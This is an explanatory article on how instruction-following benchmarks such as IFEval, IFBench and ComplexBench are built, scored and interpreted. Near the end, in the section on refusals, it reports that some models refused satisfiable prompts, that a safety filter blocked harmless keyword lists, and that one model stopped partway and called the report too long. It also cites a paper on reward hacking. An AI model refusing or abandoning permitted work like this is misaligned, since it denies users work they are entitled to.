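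IFEval++ also helps to show whether GPT-5 had memorised IFEval's prompts, which have been public since 2023. Dong and colleagues report how often a model passed both the original prompt and one variant. GPT-5 did so 93.3% of the time when the prompt was reworded, 93.0% when a constraint was added and 93.7% when a constraint or the task was changed. Its accuracy on the variants alone must be at least as high, so the changes lowered its accuracy by no more than 3 points. GPT-5 evidently did not depend on the exact prompts. However, all the variants use the same 25 types of constraint, so they cannot show how it would do on other types.

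### IFBench and its new constraints

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, a benchmark that tests models on 58 new types of constraint. Some came from language-model users who described constraints they had tried. The researchers, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only the constraints for which they could easily write a verifier.

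| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 14 | Nest brackets at least five levels deep |
| Words | 13 | Use only words whose length is a prime number |
| Custom | 11 | List the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order |
| Count | 9 | Mention a minimum number of different people |
| Ratio | 5 | Write two statements for every question |
| Sentence | 3 | Make each sentence a set number of words longer than the last |
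| Copy | 3 | Copy the words between two given positions |

The researchers made the 300 test prompts by adding these constraints to user requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used conversations that WildChat's makers had not released, so that no model could have trained on them. People then checked that each constraint suited its request, since a constraint about code would make no sense in a request for a summary.

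Unlike entries in the other categories, those in the custom category are complete prompts. Some are closed tasks with one correct answer, such as "Count from 10 to 50 but only print multiples of 7". Some of the other constraints are harder to verify than word counts. For instance, a program that checks whether a response starts with a verb has to identify parts of speech, which is error-prone.

*LIFT* (2026) notes that IFBench and IFEval both check every constraint against the entire response, and that neither scores how well the response does the main task. But a user may well want, for example, only the opening paragraph to be short. *LIFT* introduces a benchmark that can apply a constraint to one section and includes the main task in the score.

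IFBench comes in two forms. In the single-turn form, the prompt contains the request and its constraints. In the multi-turn form, the model sees a request, an existing response and a follow-up message asking it to rewrite that response to meet a constraint. After training on single-turn prompts, one version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 45.9% on the single-turn form and 71.7% on the multi-turn form. Because results can differ this widely, a published IFBench score needs to be labeled with the form used. The gap does not prove that rewriting is easier, since the two forms use different sets of prompts.

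### Overfitting or harder constraints?

When Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench in 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. The paper gives exact pairs of scores for some smaller open models:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 31.3 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 16.7 |

Because the two benchmarks present and score their tasks in the same way, Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap in scores to the unfamiliar constraints. They conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, learning its 25 types of constraint but not how to follow constraints in general. Developers had trained models on those types. The technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, for example, describes training data that combines generated instructions with constraints from IFEval's list.

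But the new constraints might also be harder. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included difficult ones, such as using only words of prime length, which most people would struggle to do for a whole paragraph. The number of constraints is an unlikely explanation, because IFBench prompts have at most two, while IFEval prompts have up to three.

GPT-4's original IFEval score gives a rough idea of how much difficulty matters. The model scored 76.9% on responses that Zhou and colleagues collected in November 2023, the month they published the benchmark, so OpenAI can hardly have trained it on IFEval. OpenAI's later GPT-4.1 scored below 50% on IFBench when that benchmark was new. Overfitting to IFEval cannot explain this gap of more than 26 points, because OpenAI had not seen either test when it trained the model being tested. Familiarity may still have contributed, since GPT-4's ordinary training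 data probably included word limits and bullet points, which made IFEval's constraints more familiar to it than IFBench's prime-length words were to GPT-4.1.

Scores by category also suggest that difficulty affects performance. An earlier training stage of Tülu 3 met 45.3% of IFBench's count constraints but only 7.0% of its word constraints, although both categories were new. *ComplexIF*, which uses IFBench constraints in longer conversations, finds that categories rank similarly across 14 models from different developers. Sentence and custom constraints were among the three hardest categories for every model, and ratio constraints were among the two easiest. Formatting was the main exception. Two open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B, passed about 32% of the format constraints, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 73.2%. This gap may well reflect differences in training.

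The best evidence for overfitting comes from experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues that changed only the training and kept the test the same. They trained models on IFEval's own types of constraint, with rewards from verifiers, but used different numbers from those in the test. For example, a model might be trained on maximum lengths of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on maximum lengths of 1 to 20. These models did consistently worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's range or a wider one. Difficulty cannot explain this, because every model was given the same test. In another experiment, adding IFEval's constraint types to the training data improved results on IFEval but made much less difference on IFBench.

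In some cases, training also helped with constraint types it did not include. Leaving out all the training constraints on letter case, or all those on detectable format, barely lowered the IFEval score. Training on IFEval's types and 29 others raised the Tülu model's score on IFBench's word constraints from 7.0% to 48.1%. But part of that gain may come from overlap, because one of the 29 types requires a keyword at a given position in a given sentence, and IFBench has a constraint with practically the same wording.

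Models had therefore learned some habits specific to IFEval, but IFBench would have produced lower scores even without overfitting. The gap between a model's scores on the two benchmarks does not measure how much it has overfitted. A fair measure would need old and new constraints of equal difficulty.

### IFBench scores in 2026

IFBench scores rose quickly. In November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 led the *IFBench Benchmark*, a public ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, with 83.3%. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, an open-weight Chinese model, followed with 82.9% each.

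These scores are not directly comparable with some earlier ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company runs 294 single-turn prompts five times each, but not the multi-turn form, and reports the average prompt-level accuracy under loose scoring.

In 2025, Artificial Analysis added IFBench to its Intelligence Index, a combined score for general ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis said in an article by Ai2 (2026) that the company did so because developers cared a lot about whether models followed instructions, and most other benchmarks measured this only indirectly, for instance by requiring a certain answer format. According to the article, published on 11 May, IFBench had not saturated, although most benchmarks in the index do so within about six months.

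Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from the index "due to saturation", explaining that it no longer distinguished the leading models well enough. The company still runs the benchmark on new models.

The scores in Ai2's article fit poorly with that explanation. In May, Grok 4.20 scored 82.9% on IFBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 77.1% and GPT-5.5 75.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. These scores varied widely but didn't follow the models' general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same Intelligence Index score as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. MiniMax-M3, one of the leaders on IFBench, scored 44 on the index in June, when the top model scored 60.

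The top IFBench score had also nearly levelled off, rising only 0.4 points between May and November. This saturation differs from IFEval's because the best models still fail about one prompt in six. Some of those prompts may be very hard, and others may be faulty.

Jackson argues that the ranking is unusual because following complex instructions has little in common with what most laboratories train for, such as coding and using software tools, so it rarely improves as a by-product. If so, a high score mostly shows that the developer has trained for constraints. Scores could also reflect a choice about priorities, since a model may break an odd constraint to give a better answer.

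That possibility matters because several technical reports on leading models rely on IFBench's constraint scores alone to measure instruction following, according to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026).

### Generating new items

A fixed set of prompts becomes less useful as models improve and developers train on similar material. Test makers can generate new prompts, either from real requests or by combining existing parts.

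*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a benchmark that a company built from requests to its own AI systems. A language model identifies possible constraints in each request and writes verifiers for them. The pipeline then runs the verifiers on separate test cases and checks that they match the constraints. About a third of the requests pass every check, leaving 1,000 prompts and about 1,800 verifiers.

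The constraints in this benchmark differ from IFEval's. Many concern JSON, a text format for structured data, and specify which fields a response must contain or how long each may be. The benchmark suits the company better than a public one would, but it includes only requests with constraints a program can check. The two thirds of requests that were excluded may ask for quite different things.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* aims for prompts that a model passes about half the time. Prompts that a model almost always passes or almost always fails give little information about its exact level. Statisticians measure the information in a single attempt by p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a pass. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so one attempt at a prompt the model passes half the time gives about as much information as five attempts at one it passes 95% of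 the time.

The method places prompts and models on the same scale using the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a prompt's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is 1 higher, the chance is 73%.

To set up the scale, the researchers made 500 prompts by randomly combining ordinary requests with up to three constraints from IFEval and IFBench. Nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters tried each prompt 40 times. The researchers kept the 183 prompts that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time. On each of the other 317, every model passed either more than 80% or less than 20% of the time, so random combination alone is a wasteful way to write a test.

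When a new model falls outside the range of the nine, a search program looks for prompts near its limit:

1. It chooses a request, a number of constraints and a compatible set of constraints.
2. It gives the resulting prompt to the model several times and estimates the pass rate, p.
3. It gives the combination a score of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 0 at a pass rate of 0% or 100%.
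4. It favours choices that have scored well. If prompts are too easy it tends to add constraints, and if they are too hard it tends to use fewer.

The researchers tested the search on the nine original models. The average predicted chance of a pass on the prompts found for each model ranged from 35% to 56%, so the search missed its 50% target by up to 15 percentage points. But it found harder prompts for better models, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between ability and difficulty.

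Falcon-H1R-7B, a model from outside the original group, had an estimated ability of 1.38 on the original prompts, above the group's maximum of 0.96. Too few of those prompts were at its level to place it accurately. Adding 49 new prompts raised the estimate to 1.76, which increased the model's predicted chance of passing a prompt of difficulty 1 from 59% to 68%.

The method still depends on its 83 types of constraint. A developer who trains a model on all 83 will have prepared it for every combination the method can produce, including those the model has never seen. New combinations protect against memorised prompts, but preventing overfitting to the constraint types requires new types and new verifiers.

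New verifiers can introduce bugs. The researchers first wrote their own versions of IFEval's 25 verifiers. When they compared these with the originals, they found three bugs, including one in how the program separated paragraphs. They then switched to the original code.

The model that writes the prompts also affects scores. In *ComplexIF*, almost all the tested models scored higher on tasks generated by Claude Opus than on the rest, by up to 12.0 points. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 2.8 points lower on them. A test maker who switches generators between two editions of a benchmark could therefore mistake a change in the prompts for progress in the models.

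## Interpreting a score

GPT-4 met 83.6% of the constraints in IFEval but passed only 76.9% of the prompts, mostly because a response passes only if it meets every constraint in the prompt. A score also depends on how the prompts are worded, which prompts the test maker happened to choose, and whether the model could do the task at all.

### The arithmetic of several constraints

Suppose that a model meets each of k constraints with the same probability p, and that meeting one constraint has no effect on the chance of meeting another. The probability of meeting all of them is then:

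P(all k met) = p^k

If a model meets each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets two constraints together 90% of the time, five 77% of the time and ten 60% of the time. Prompts with many constraints are common in practice. Instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, contain about 11.9 constraints on average. At the same 95% rate, a model would meet all the constraints in a twelve-constraint instruction 54% of the time.

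IFEval's published scores allow a check of the formula. With GPT-4's rate of 0.836 per constraint, and 305 prompts with one constraint, 179 with two and 57 with three, the expected share of prompts passed is:

(305 × 0.836 + 179 × 0.836² + 57 × 0.836³) / 541 = 0.764

The table compares this prediction with the strict scores that Zhou and colleagues measured.

| Score (%) | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
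| By instruction, measured | 83.6 | 55.8 |
| By prompt, predicted | 76.4 | 43.5 |
| By prompt, measured | 76.9 | 43.1 |

Both predictions are within half a point of the measured scores. This doesn't prove that the models meet each constraint independently, because more than half the prompts have only one constraint and so can't test it. But if GPT-4 had always met or missed all the constraints in a prompt together, it would have scored about 84% by prompt, well above the measured 76.9%.

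The formula also depends on what a benchmark counts as one constraint. Stanford AIMS Lab shows an IFBench prompt that requires five keywords to appear one, two, three, five and seven times. IFBench counts this as one constraint, and the prompt has a solve rate of 10%. A model that got each of the five counts right 63% of the time, independently of the others, would also solve the prompt about 10% of the time.

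### Success rates under load

The formula needs the right value of p, and a rate measured with one constraint at a time can be badly wrong for prompts with ten. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested 216 of IFEval's requests with one to ten compatible constraints, keeping each request the same as the number of constraints changed. IFEval's own prompts do not allow this comparison.

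One way to predict how often a model will meet all ten constraints is to multiply its success rates on the individual constraints. The prediction was off by an average of 34 percentage points when those rates came from prompts with one constraint, but by only 2 points when they came from prompts with ten. So multiplying works well, but the rates fall as constraints are added.

A second benchmark by Harada and colleagues, which adds style rules to short programming tasks, has an extreme example. When the only rule was a maximum line length, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97% of the time. With five other rules added, those rates fell to 20% and 2%, respectively. One added rule required a licence notice in the code, and long lines in that notice may account for part of the drop.

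A developer can see this decline without testing every combination. Harada and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a curve that predicts the chance of success from the number of constraints alone. When fitted to prompts with up to nine constraints, it predicted the results for ten to within 3 points on average. When fitted only to prompts with up to five, the error was 15 points. About 50 requests at each number of constraints gave stable estimates.

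Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 newer models on prompts with one to twelve constraints. The benchmark has 36 types of constraint, all checked by programs, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. Averaged over the models, the success rate per constraint followed this curve:

rate at k constraints = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

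Each added constraint therefore lowered the rate for all of them by about 8%. The decline was slowest for Claude Opus 4.7, at 2.3%. Even at that rate, a model that meets 95% of constraints when given one at a time would meet 77% of them in prompts with ten. It would meet all ten only 7% of the time, compared with 60% if its rate had stayed at 95%.

GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, but it passed fewer than half the prompts once they had seven constraints. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six constraints, and twelve of the models did so at three or fewer.

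### Where independence breaks down

Vasileva also measured the correlation between pairs of constraints in the same response, where 0 means that failing one doesn't change the chance of failing the other and 1 means that they always pass or fail together. The average over 601 pairs was only 0.067. Most of the pairs with higher correlations depended on the same feature of the text. For example, two constraints that both rely on the number of sentences had a correlation of 0.50, since a response with the wrong number fails both.

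The correlations support a narrower claim than Vasileva's conclusion that the constraints do not interfere with one another, because they compare prompts with equal numbers of constraints. If an extra constraint makes all the others a little harder, failures can still look independent among prompts with eight constraints. The falling success rates suggest this kind of interference. A Japanese benchmark, *neoAI-InstructBench*, also reports that instructions tend to interfere with one another, and GPT-5.2 completed 67% of its tasks.

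Even when failures are nearly independent, the formula can give the wrong pass rate if p is an average over different models. With eight constraints, Vasileva's 15 models met 40.7% of constraints and passed 5.7% of prompts, but the formula gives 0.407⁸, or 0.08%. Suppose one model meets each constraint 80% of the time and another never meets any. Their average rate is 40%, for which the formula gives a pass rate of 0.07% with eight constraints. But the first model passes 17% of such prompts and the second passes none, so the average is about 8%. The same problem arises within a single model when some types of constraint are much easier than others.

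*ComplexIF* has a similar gap. Each of its 1,245 program-checked tasks has one to three constraints, which a user states at different points in a conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 14 models tested, met every constraint in 48.4% of tasks. The models averaged 33.4% on tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three.

The models met between 33.4% and 40.1% of individual constraints, however many constraints a task had. If they met each constraint independently at the upper rate, they would meet all the constraints in 16.1% of tasks with two and 6.4% of tasks with three. The actual results are better than this, partly because of differences between models and between constraints. Task selection probably contributes too. The researchers kept a task only if at least one of eight responses from a strong model met all its constraints, which likely removed more of the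 hard constraints from tasks with three than from tasks with one.

*ComplexIF* also checked whether models lose track of constraints during a conversation. In conversations of four to ten user turns, length made no detectable difference, and models met constraints from the first turn as often as those from the last. This may not hold for much longer conversations, since *SEQUOR* found that accuracy fell over 50 turns.

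### Five hundred keywords and seven mixed constraints

A much longer list of constraints can be easier to follow than a short one. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, which asks for a business report containing up to 500 given words. The best of the 20 models tested, which came from seven providers, included 68% of the words when the list had 500. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes the strongest models' results as "threshold decay", in which accuracy stayed stable up to a certain number of words and then dropped more sharply, so a formula fitted to short lists would miss the drop.

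That result is now out of date. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test with newer models in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (May 2026). These models included all 500 words, so Arize had to lengthen the list to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave words out at around 750. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words at 5,000, although its score dipped at 4,000.

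Arize treats the keyword test as a good proxy for following many instructions in general, though it notes that the test isn't proof. Vasileva's results are evidence against using it as a proxy, since the same GPT-5.5 failed most prompts with seven mixed constraints. The results differ partly because IFScale gives credit for each word. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks 50, so it would fail a test that required them all.

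A score also depends on the kind of constraint. A required word fits into almost any sentence, and nothing the model writes later can undo it, whereas an exact number of sentences depends on the whole text. In Vasileva's test, models included required words 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 80% of the time over prompts of all sizes. For the number of sentences, the rate fell from 100% to 54%. A claim that a model can follow a certain number of instructions therefore means little without the types of instruction and the scoring rule.

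### Changes in wording

A model may pass a prompt in one wording and fail it in another. Zhou and Shbita cite a drop of up to 61.8% in IFEval scores when prompts are reformulated, a figure from Dong and colleagues' work on IFEval++. This number is easy to misread because the model must pass all ten versions of a prompt to get credit, so a model that sometimes fails scores lower even if none of the versions is harder than the original.

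A test maker can separate the effect of wording from chance by also running the original prompt ten times. Suppose a model passes all ten repeats for 75% of the prompts and all ten rewordings for 60%. The 15-point difference is then a fair estimate of how much the changes in wording lower the score. This comparison requires normal random sampling. If the model always picks its most likely next token, the ten repeats will be nearly identical and the baseline will be too high.

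The order of the constraints may also affect a score. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found a bias towards instructions earlier in the list. Vasileva shuffled the constraints and found almost no relation between position and success, with an average absolute correlation of 0.029. Order may matter only in long lists, but shuffling the constraints is an easy precaution. Translation can also change a score. Zhou and Shbita report that scores on ComplexBench, which mixes several kinds of instruction, differ by 2% to 4% between the English and Chinese versions.

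Zhou and Shbita see this sensitivity as a symptom of complex instruction following being an ill-defined task, meaning its goals or standards are partly unstated, ambiguous or subjective. In their view, existing benchmarks cover too few realistic requests, combine different kinds of failure in one number and often rely on unstable LLM judges. They recommend including rewordings and reorderings in the test and reporting a separate score for each kind of failure.

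An example from another task, turning written descriptions into diagrams, supports the advice on separate scores. Changing the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for logic from 67.7 to 80.6, while its combined score fell. A developer who looked only at the combined score would have rejected a change that reduced one of the model's weaknesses.

The label "ill-defined" applies more to the quality of a response than to its length or format, which are all that IFEval checks. The criticism therefore applies mainly to using an IFEval score as a measure of instruction following in general, and much less to using it as a measure of how well a model follows IFEval's 25 types of constraint.

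### How much of a score is chance

A benchmark contains only some of the prompts that its makers could have written, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. If p is the share of prompts passed and n is the number of prompts, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If test makers repeatedly drew new sets of similar prompts and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true pass rate. GPT-4 scored 77% on IFEval's 541 prompts, which gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 / 541) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points either way. The score is therefore compatible with a true pass rate of about 73% to 80%.

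Smaller tests are much less precise. The Spanish part of *M-IFEval* (2025), which extends IFEval to Spanish, French and Japanese, has 115 prompts. *When Models Can't Follow* (Young, Gillins and Matthews, 2025) tested 256 models on only 20 prompts. Testing many models helps to show which prompts are hard in general, but it does not narrow the interval for any one model. The table gives intervals for several tests at two example scores, 50% and 77%, the second of which is close to GPT-4's result on IFEval.

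| Test | Prompts | Score | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ComplexIF*, tasks checked by programs | 1,245 | 48.4% | ±2.8 |
| IFEval | 541 | 77% | ±3.5 |
| IFBench | 300 | 50% | ±5.7 |
| *M-IFEval*, Spanish | 115 | 77% | ±7.7 |
| Young and colleagues | 20 | 50% | ±21.9 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many prompts, and repeating the same prompts is not a substitute. Artificial Analysis runs each IFBench prompt five times, which reduces the random variation in a model's results, but the benchmark still has only 294 prompts. At a score of 83.3%, the interval is about 4 points either way, so the 0.4-point gap between first and second place in Artificial Analysis's November 2026 ranking does not show that one model is better.

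Comparing two models on the same prompts gives a more precise answer than comparing two separate intervals, because the prompts that both models pass or both fail cancel out. Suppose that model A passes 30 IFEval prompts that model B fails, and B passes 12 that A fails. A's lead is 18 prompts, or 3.3 points. The 95% interval for a difference of this kind is:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

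Here b is 30, c is 12 and n is 541, which gives a lead of 3.3 points, plus or minus 2.3. The lead is probably real, although the models' separate intervals of plus or minus 3.5 points would overlap. Publishing the result for each prompt, not only the total, makes this comparison possible.

Constraints in the same prompt share a response, so IFEval's 834 constraints are not independent trials. Resampling whole prompts is a safer way to estimate a score's uncertainty. Some implementations also combine scores. UK Government BEIS's *IFEval* reports a final accuracy that averages the strict and loose scores by prompt and by instruction. For GPT-4 this average would be 81.3%, but the uncertainty formula for a simple percentage does not apply because the average is not the percentage of prompts or instructions the model followed.

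These intervals do not account for mistakes in the test itself. A verifier that miscounts paragraphs, for example, will make the same error no matter how many prompts it checks.

### Inability and non-compliance

IFEval includes prompts that require a certain letter to appear a set number of times. Suppose a prompt asks for a description of a kettle that uses the letter "k" exactly 17 times, and the response uses it 15 times. The verifier records a failure, just as it would if the response had ignored the constraint. But language models work with tokens, which usually contain several letters, and the model may be unable to keep an exact count of letters while it writes.

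Young and colleagues found that pass rates differed widely between kinds of task. The models passed 12.0% of the prompts that required manipulating strings, such as extracting letters from a word and reversing them, and 66.9% of those that tested constraints. On a prompt about the first prime number after 10,000, the pass rate was 66.4%. Models that could identify the prime but not reverse some letters probably had trouble with the string operation itself rather than with following instructions in general.

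A failure counts as non-compliance if the model can produce the requested response and can tell that the user wants it, but produces something else. Both conditions need evidence from outside the failed prompt. Testers can look for it by changing one thing at a time:

| Change to the kettle prompt | What success would suggest |
|---|---|
| Supply a finished text and ask how often "k" appears | The model can count letters, though perhaps not while writing |
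| Ask for the letter 3 times instead of 17 | The model can use the constraint, and the larger number is the difficulty |
| Add "Check the count before you answer" | The model could have done better on the original prompt |
| Return the response and ask whether it meets the constraint | The model can recognise the failure |
| Allow more reasoning or a longer response | The original test settings limited the result |

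The added text must not contain information that would make the task easier for a person. "Check the count" is acceptable because it only repeats what the prompt already required, but a list of 17 suitable words is not, because it completes part of the task. Changing the sampling settings or briefly training the model on a few examples can also reveal an ability the model already has, as long as the training is too small to teach the skill from scratch.

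These controls give a lower limit on non-compliance. Suppose that a model fails 40 of 100 prompts and passes 12 of those 40 after the reminder to check. If a second run of the original prompts would have rescued 4 of them by luck, the reminder accounts for about 8. The model evidently had the ability to pass those 8. The other 28 remain undecided, because a better control might still reveal the ability to pass some of them. (Farajidizaji and Raina used a similar idea when they counted only questions that the model had answered correctly under the usual instruction.)

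In Vasileva's experiments, asking a model to check and revise its response raised the share of prompts passed by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but had no effect for Claude Opus 4.7. Adding an instruction to plan first did not help consistently. Giving three other models five attempts raised their pass rates by at most 22 to 24 points, compared with the 51 to 54 points expected if the attempts were independent. The models mostly failed the same prompts again. They may have been unable to follow those instructions, but a stable habit would also produce the same failure each time, so we can't tell which is the cause from repeated failures alone.

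Near misses can also help interpret a score. Vasileva gives partial credit, so a 48-word response scores 0.96 when the constraint requires 50 words. On a constraint that forbids using any word twice, models averaged 78.6% in partial credit but fully met the constraint only 28.4% of the time. Vasileva interprets such gaps as a sign that a model understands a constraint but cannot maintain it. Testing that interpretation requires a baseline, because many words in any short text occur only once. Running the same request without the constraint would show how much partial credit a model gets by default. If adding the constraint doesn't bring the response closer to the target, the partial credit is not evidence that the model used the constraint.

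### Refusals, limits and settings

Some failures are refusals, blocked responses or unfinished answers rather than miscounts or ignored constraints. According to Vasileva, refusals made up about half of the failures of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on prompts that were possible to satisfy, but less than 1% for the Llama models and Grok 4.1. On Arize's long keyword lists, a safety filter blocked Claude Opus 4.7 when words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide" appeared together. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway, leaving a note that the report was too long to finish. These failures lower the score in the same way as a forgotten keyword, but would need a different remedy.

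A response can also run out of space. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning when the list exceeded 5,000 words, and produced little or no report. In Vasileva's test, raising Claude Opus 4.7's limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved it from tenth place to second, so the ranking partly reflects the settings used. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from seven other benchmarks, on which scores rose with the computation allowed for each answer, though by very different amounts.

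*ComplexIF* mainly reports results for proprietary models with reasoning on and open models mostly with reasoning off. In a separate experiment, turning reasoning on increased Qwen3.5 27B's average response from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000 and raised its score from 22.3% to 37.6%. That gain is larger than the difference of roughly 7 points between the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions. Part of the published gap between proprietary and open models may therefore come from the reasoning setting.

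Finally, a prompt may be impossible for any model to follow. Vasileva's program rejected about 32% of random combinations of four constraints as contradictory, and about 98% of combinations of twelve. *ComplexIF* also removes impossible prompts by keeping only tasks that a strong model solves at least once in eight attempts. However, passing this filter shows only that a task has a solution, and a weaker model may still lack the ability to solve it.

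## Scoring constraints that need judgement

A program can count the paragraphs in a letter, but it can't check whether the letter is friendly. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that many constraints from real users have no easily verified answer. A person or a language model has to judge these constraints, either by grading or comparing whole responses or by answering a separate question about each requirement.

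### Whole responses: AlpacaEval and MT-Bench

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench made LLM judges popular in 2023. In AlpacaEval, which the Tülu comparison used, the judge picks the better response between the tested model's and a fixed reference model's. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 usually grades the answers from 1 to 10.

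Judges of this kind tend to favour longer responses and responses from models similar to themselves. The order of the responses can also change the verdict. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, showed judges the same pairs in both orders. GPT-4 chose the same response both times for about 91% of pairs. Falcon-180B, an open model, did so for only 12% when it reasoned before answering. Averaging the results from both orders removes the advantage of position, but a judge that always picks the first response then gives every model a score of 50%, so its scores can't be used to rank models.

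Length, which closely tracked win rates in the Tülu comparison, is harder to deal with, because no swap can cancel it out. A 2024 version, length-controlled AlpacaEval, estimates how much of a model's lead comes from length and removes that part. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap + length effect + prompt effect)))

The gap is the model's general advantage over the reference model. The length effect depends on how much longer the model's response is, and the prompt effect allows for some prompts suiting one model better. After the regression estimates all three, the method sets the length effect to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose the three terms add up to 0.8 on a typical prompt, with length contributing 0.5. The win rate is then 69% before the correction and 57% after it. The method can't distinguish padding from extra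 detail the user wanted, so it may also remove some deserved credit.

Even a corrected win rate does not show whether a response met its constraints. If a user asks for a friendly note of under 50 words and both models write 80, one of them still wins.

### Separate questions for each requirement

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, split each instruction into yes-or-no questions. One of their instructions asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. It becomes eight questions, such as whether each review is just one sentence long. A single review with two sentences makes the answer to that question "no". The score is the share of all questions with the answer "yes":

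score = requirements met / all requirements

The sum runs over the whole benchmark, so an instruction with eight requirements counts for twice as much as one with four. InFoBench has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions. The instructions include the 252 user-style requests from *Self-Instruct*. Experts wrote the other 248, which are longer and have 6.3 requirements on average. In early 2024, the best of six models, a version of GPT-4, met 89.4% of the requirements.

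FollowBench, by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FollowBench*, measures how many constraints a model can handle by adding them one at a time. A request for five film recommendations becomes one for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990, and so on up to five added constraints. The model answers each version separately. The benchmark reports three scores:

- the share of instructions for which the response meets every constraint (hard satisfaction)
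- the share of individual constraints met (soft satisfaction)
- the number of levels a model passes in a row, starting from the first.

GPT-4 passed 3.3 levels in a row on average and GPT-3.5 passed 2.9. WizardLM 13B, an open model, passed only 2.2, although its AlpacaEval win rate was higher than GPT-3.5's (89.2% against 86.3%). However, counting only up to the first failure can understate a model's performance. After failing one level, GPT-4 also failed the later ones only 42.2% of the time.

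Some requirements make sense only if the model has met an earlier one. Wen, Ke and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, built ComplexBench around such dependencies. It has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 scoring questions. Some instructions set tasks to complete in sequence, and others have branches that apply only under certain conditions. A requirement counts only if the response also meets every requirement it depends on:

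credit for q = (q is met) and (everything q depends on is met)

One instruction is to describe a painting and then give details that depend on whether the painting contains an animal. The *Mona Lisa* has no animal, so the response should give its year, background and impact. A response that wrongly treats the painting as containing an animal loses credit for the scoring question on that point and for the six that depend on it, even if it gives the correct year.

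Instructions with branches can also test whether a model uses the condition at all. Wen and colleagues noticed that their annotators had made the first of two branches correct about 70% of the time, so a model could have done well by always choosing the first. They added versions of these instructions with the condition changed, for example by replacing the *Mona Lisa* with a painting of a galloping horse. GPT-4 got every version right for only 14.9% of the instructions with nested branches.

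### One letter, five requirements

Suppose a café owner gives a model this prompt: "Write to a customer whose soup was cold and offer a free dish from our menu. Apologise for the soup. Choose a vegetarian dish, then describe it in one sentence. Keep the letter friendly and sign it 'Marta'." The model writes a warm apology, offers a chicken pie, describes it in one sentence and signs the letter correctly.

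| Requirement | Judged separately | Under ComplexBench's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Apologise for the soup | Met | Met |
| Choose a vegetarian dish | Not met | Not met |
| Describe the chosen dish in one sentence | Met | Not met, since the choice was wrong |
| Keep the letter friendly | Met | Met |
| Sign it "Marta" | Met | Met |

For FollowBench, the owner would start with the first sentence of the prompt and add the requirements one at a time, collecting a new letter at each level. If the model offers the chicken pie every time but meets all the other requirements, it passes the first level and fails the other four.

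| Scoring method | Result |
|---|---|
| InFoBench | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| FollowBench, soft satisfaction at the last level | 80% |
| FollowBench, hard satisfaction at the last level | 0% |
| FollowBench, levels passed in a row | 1 of 5 |
| ComplexBench | 3 of 5, or 60% |

If the owner had added the vegetarian requirement last, the model would have passed four levels in a row instead of one, even with the same mistake. The count therefore depends partly on the order the test maker chose.

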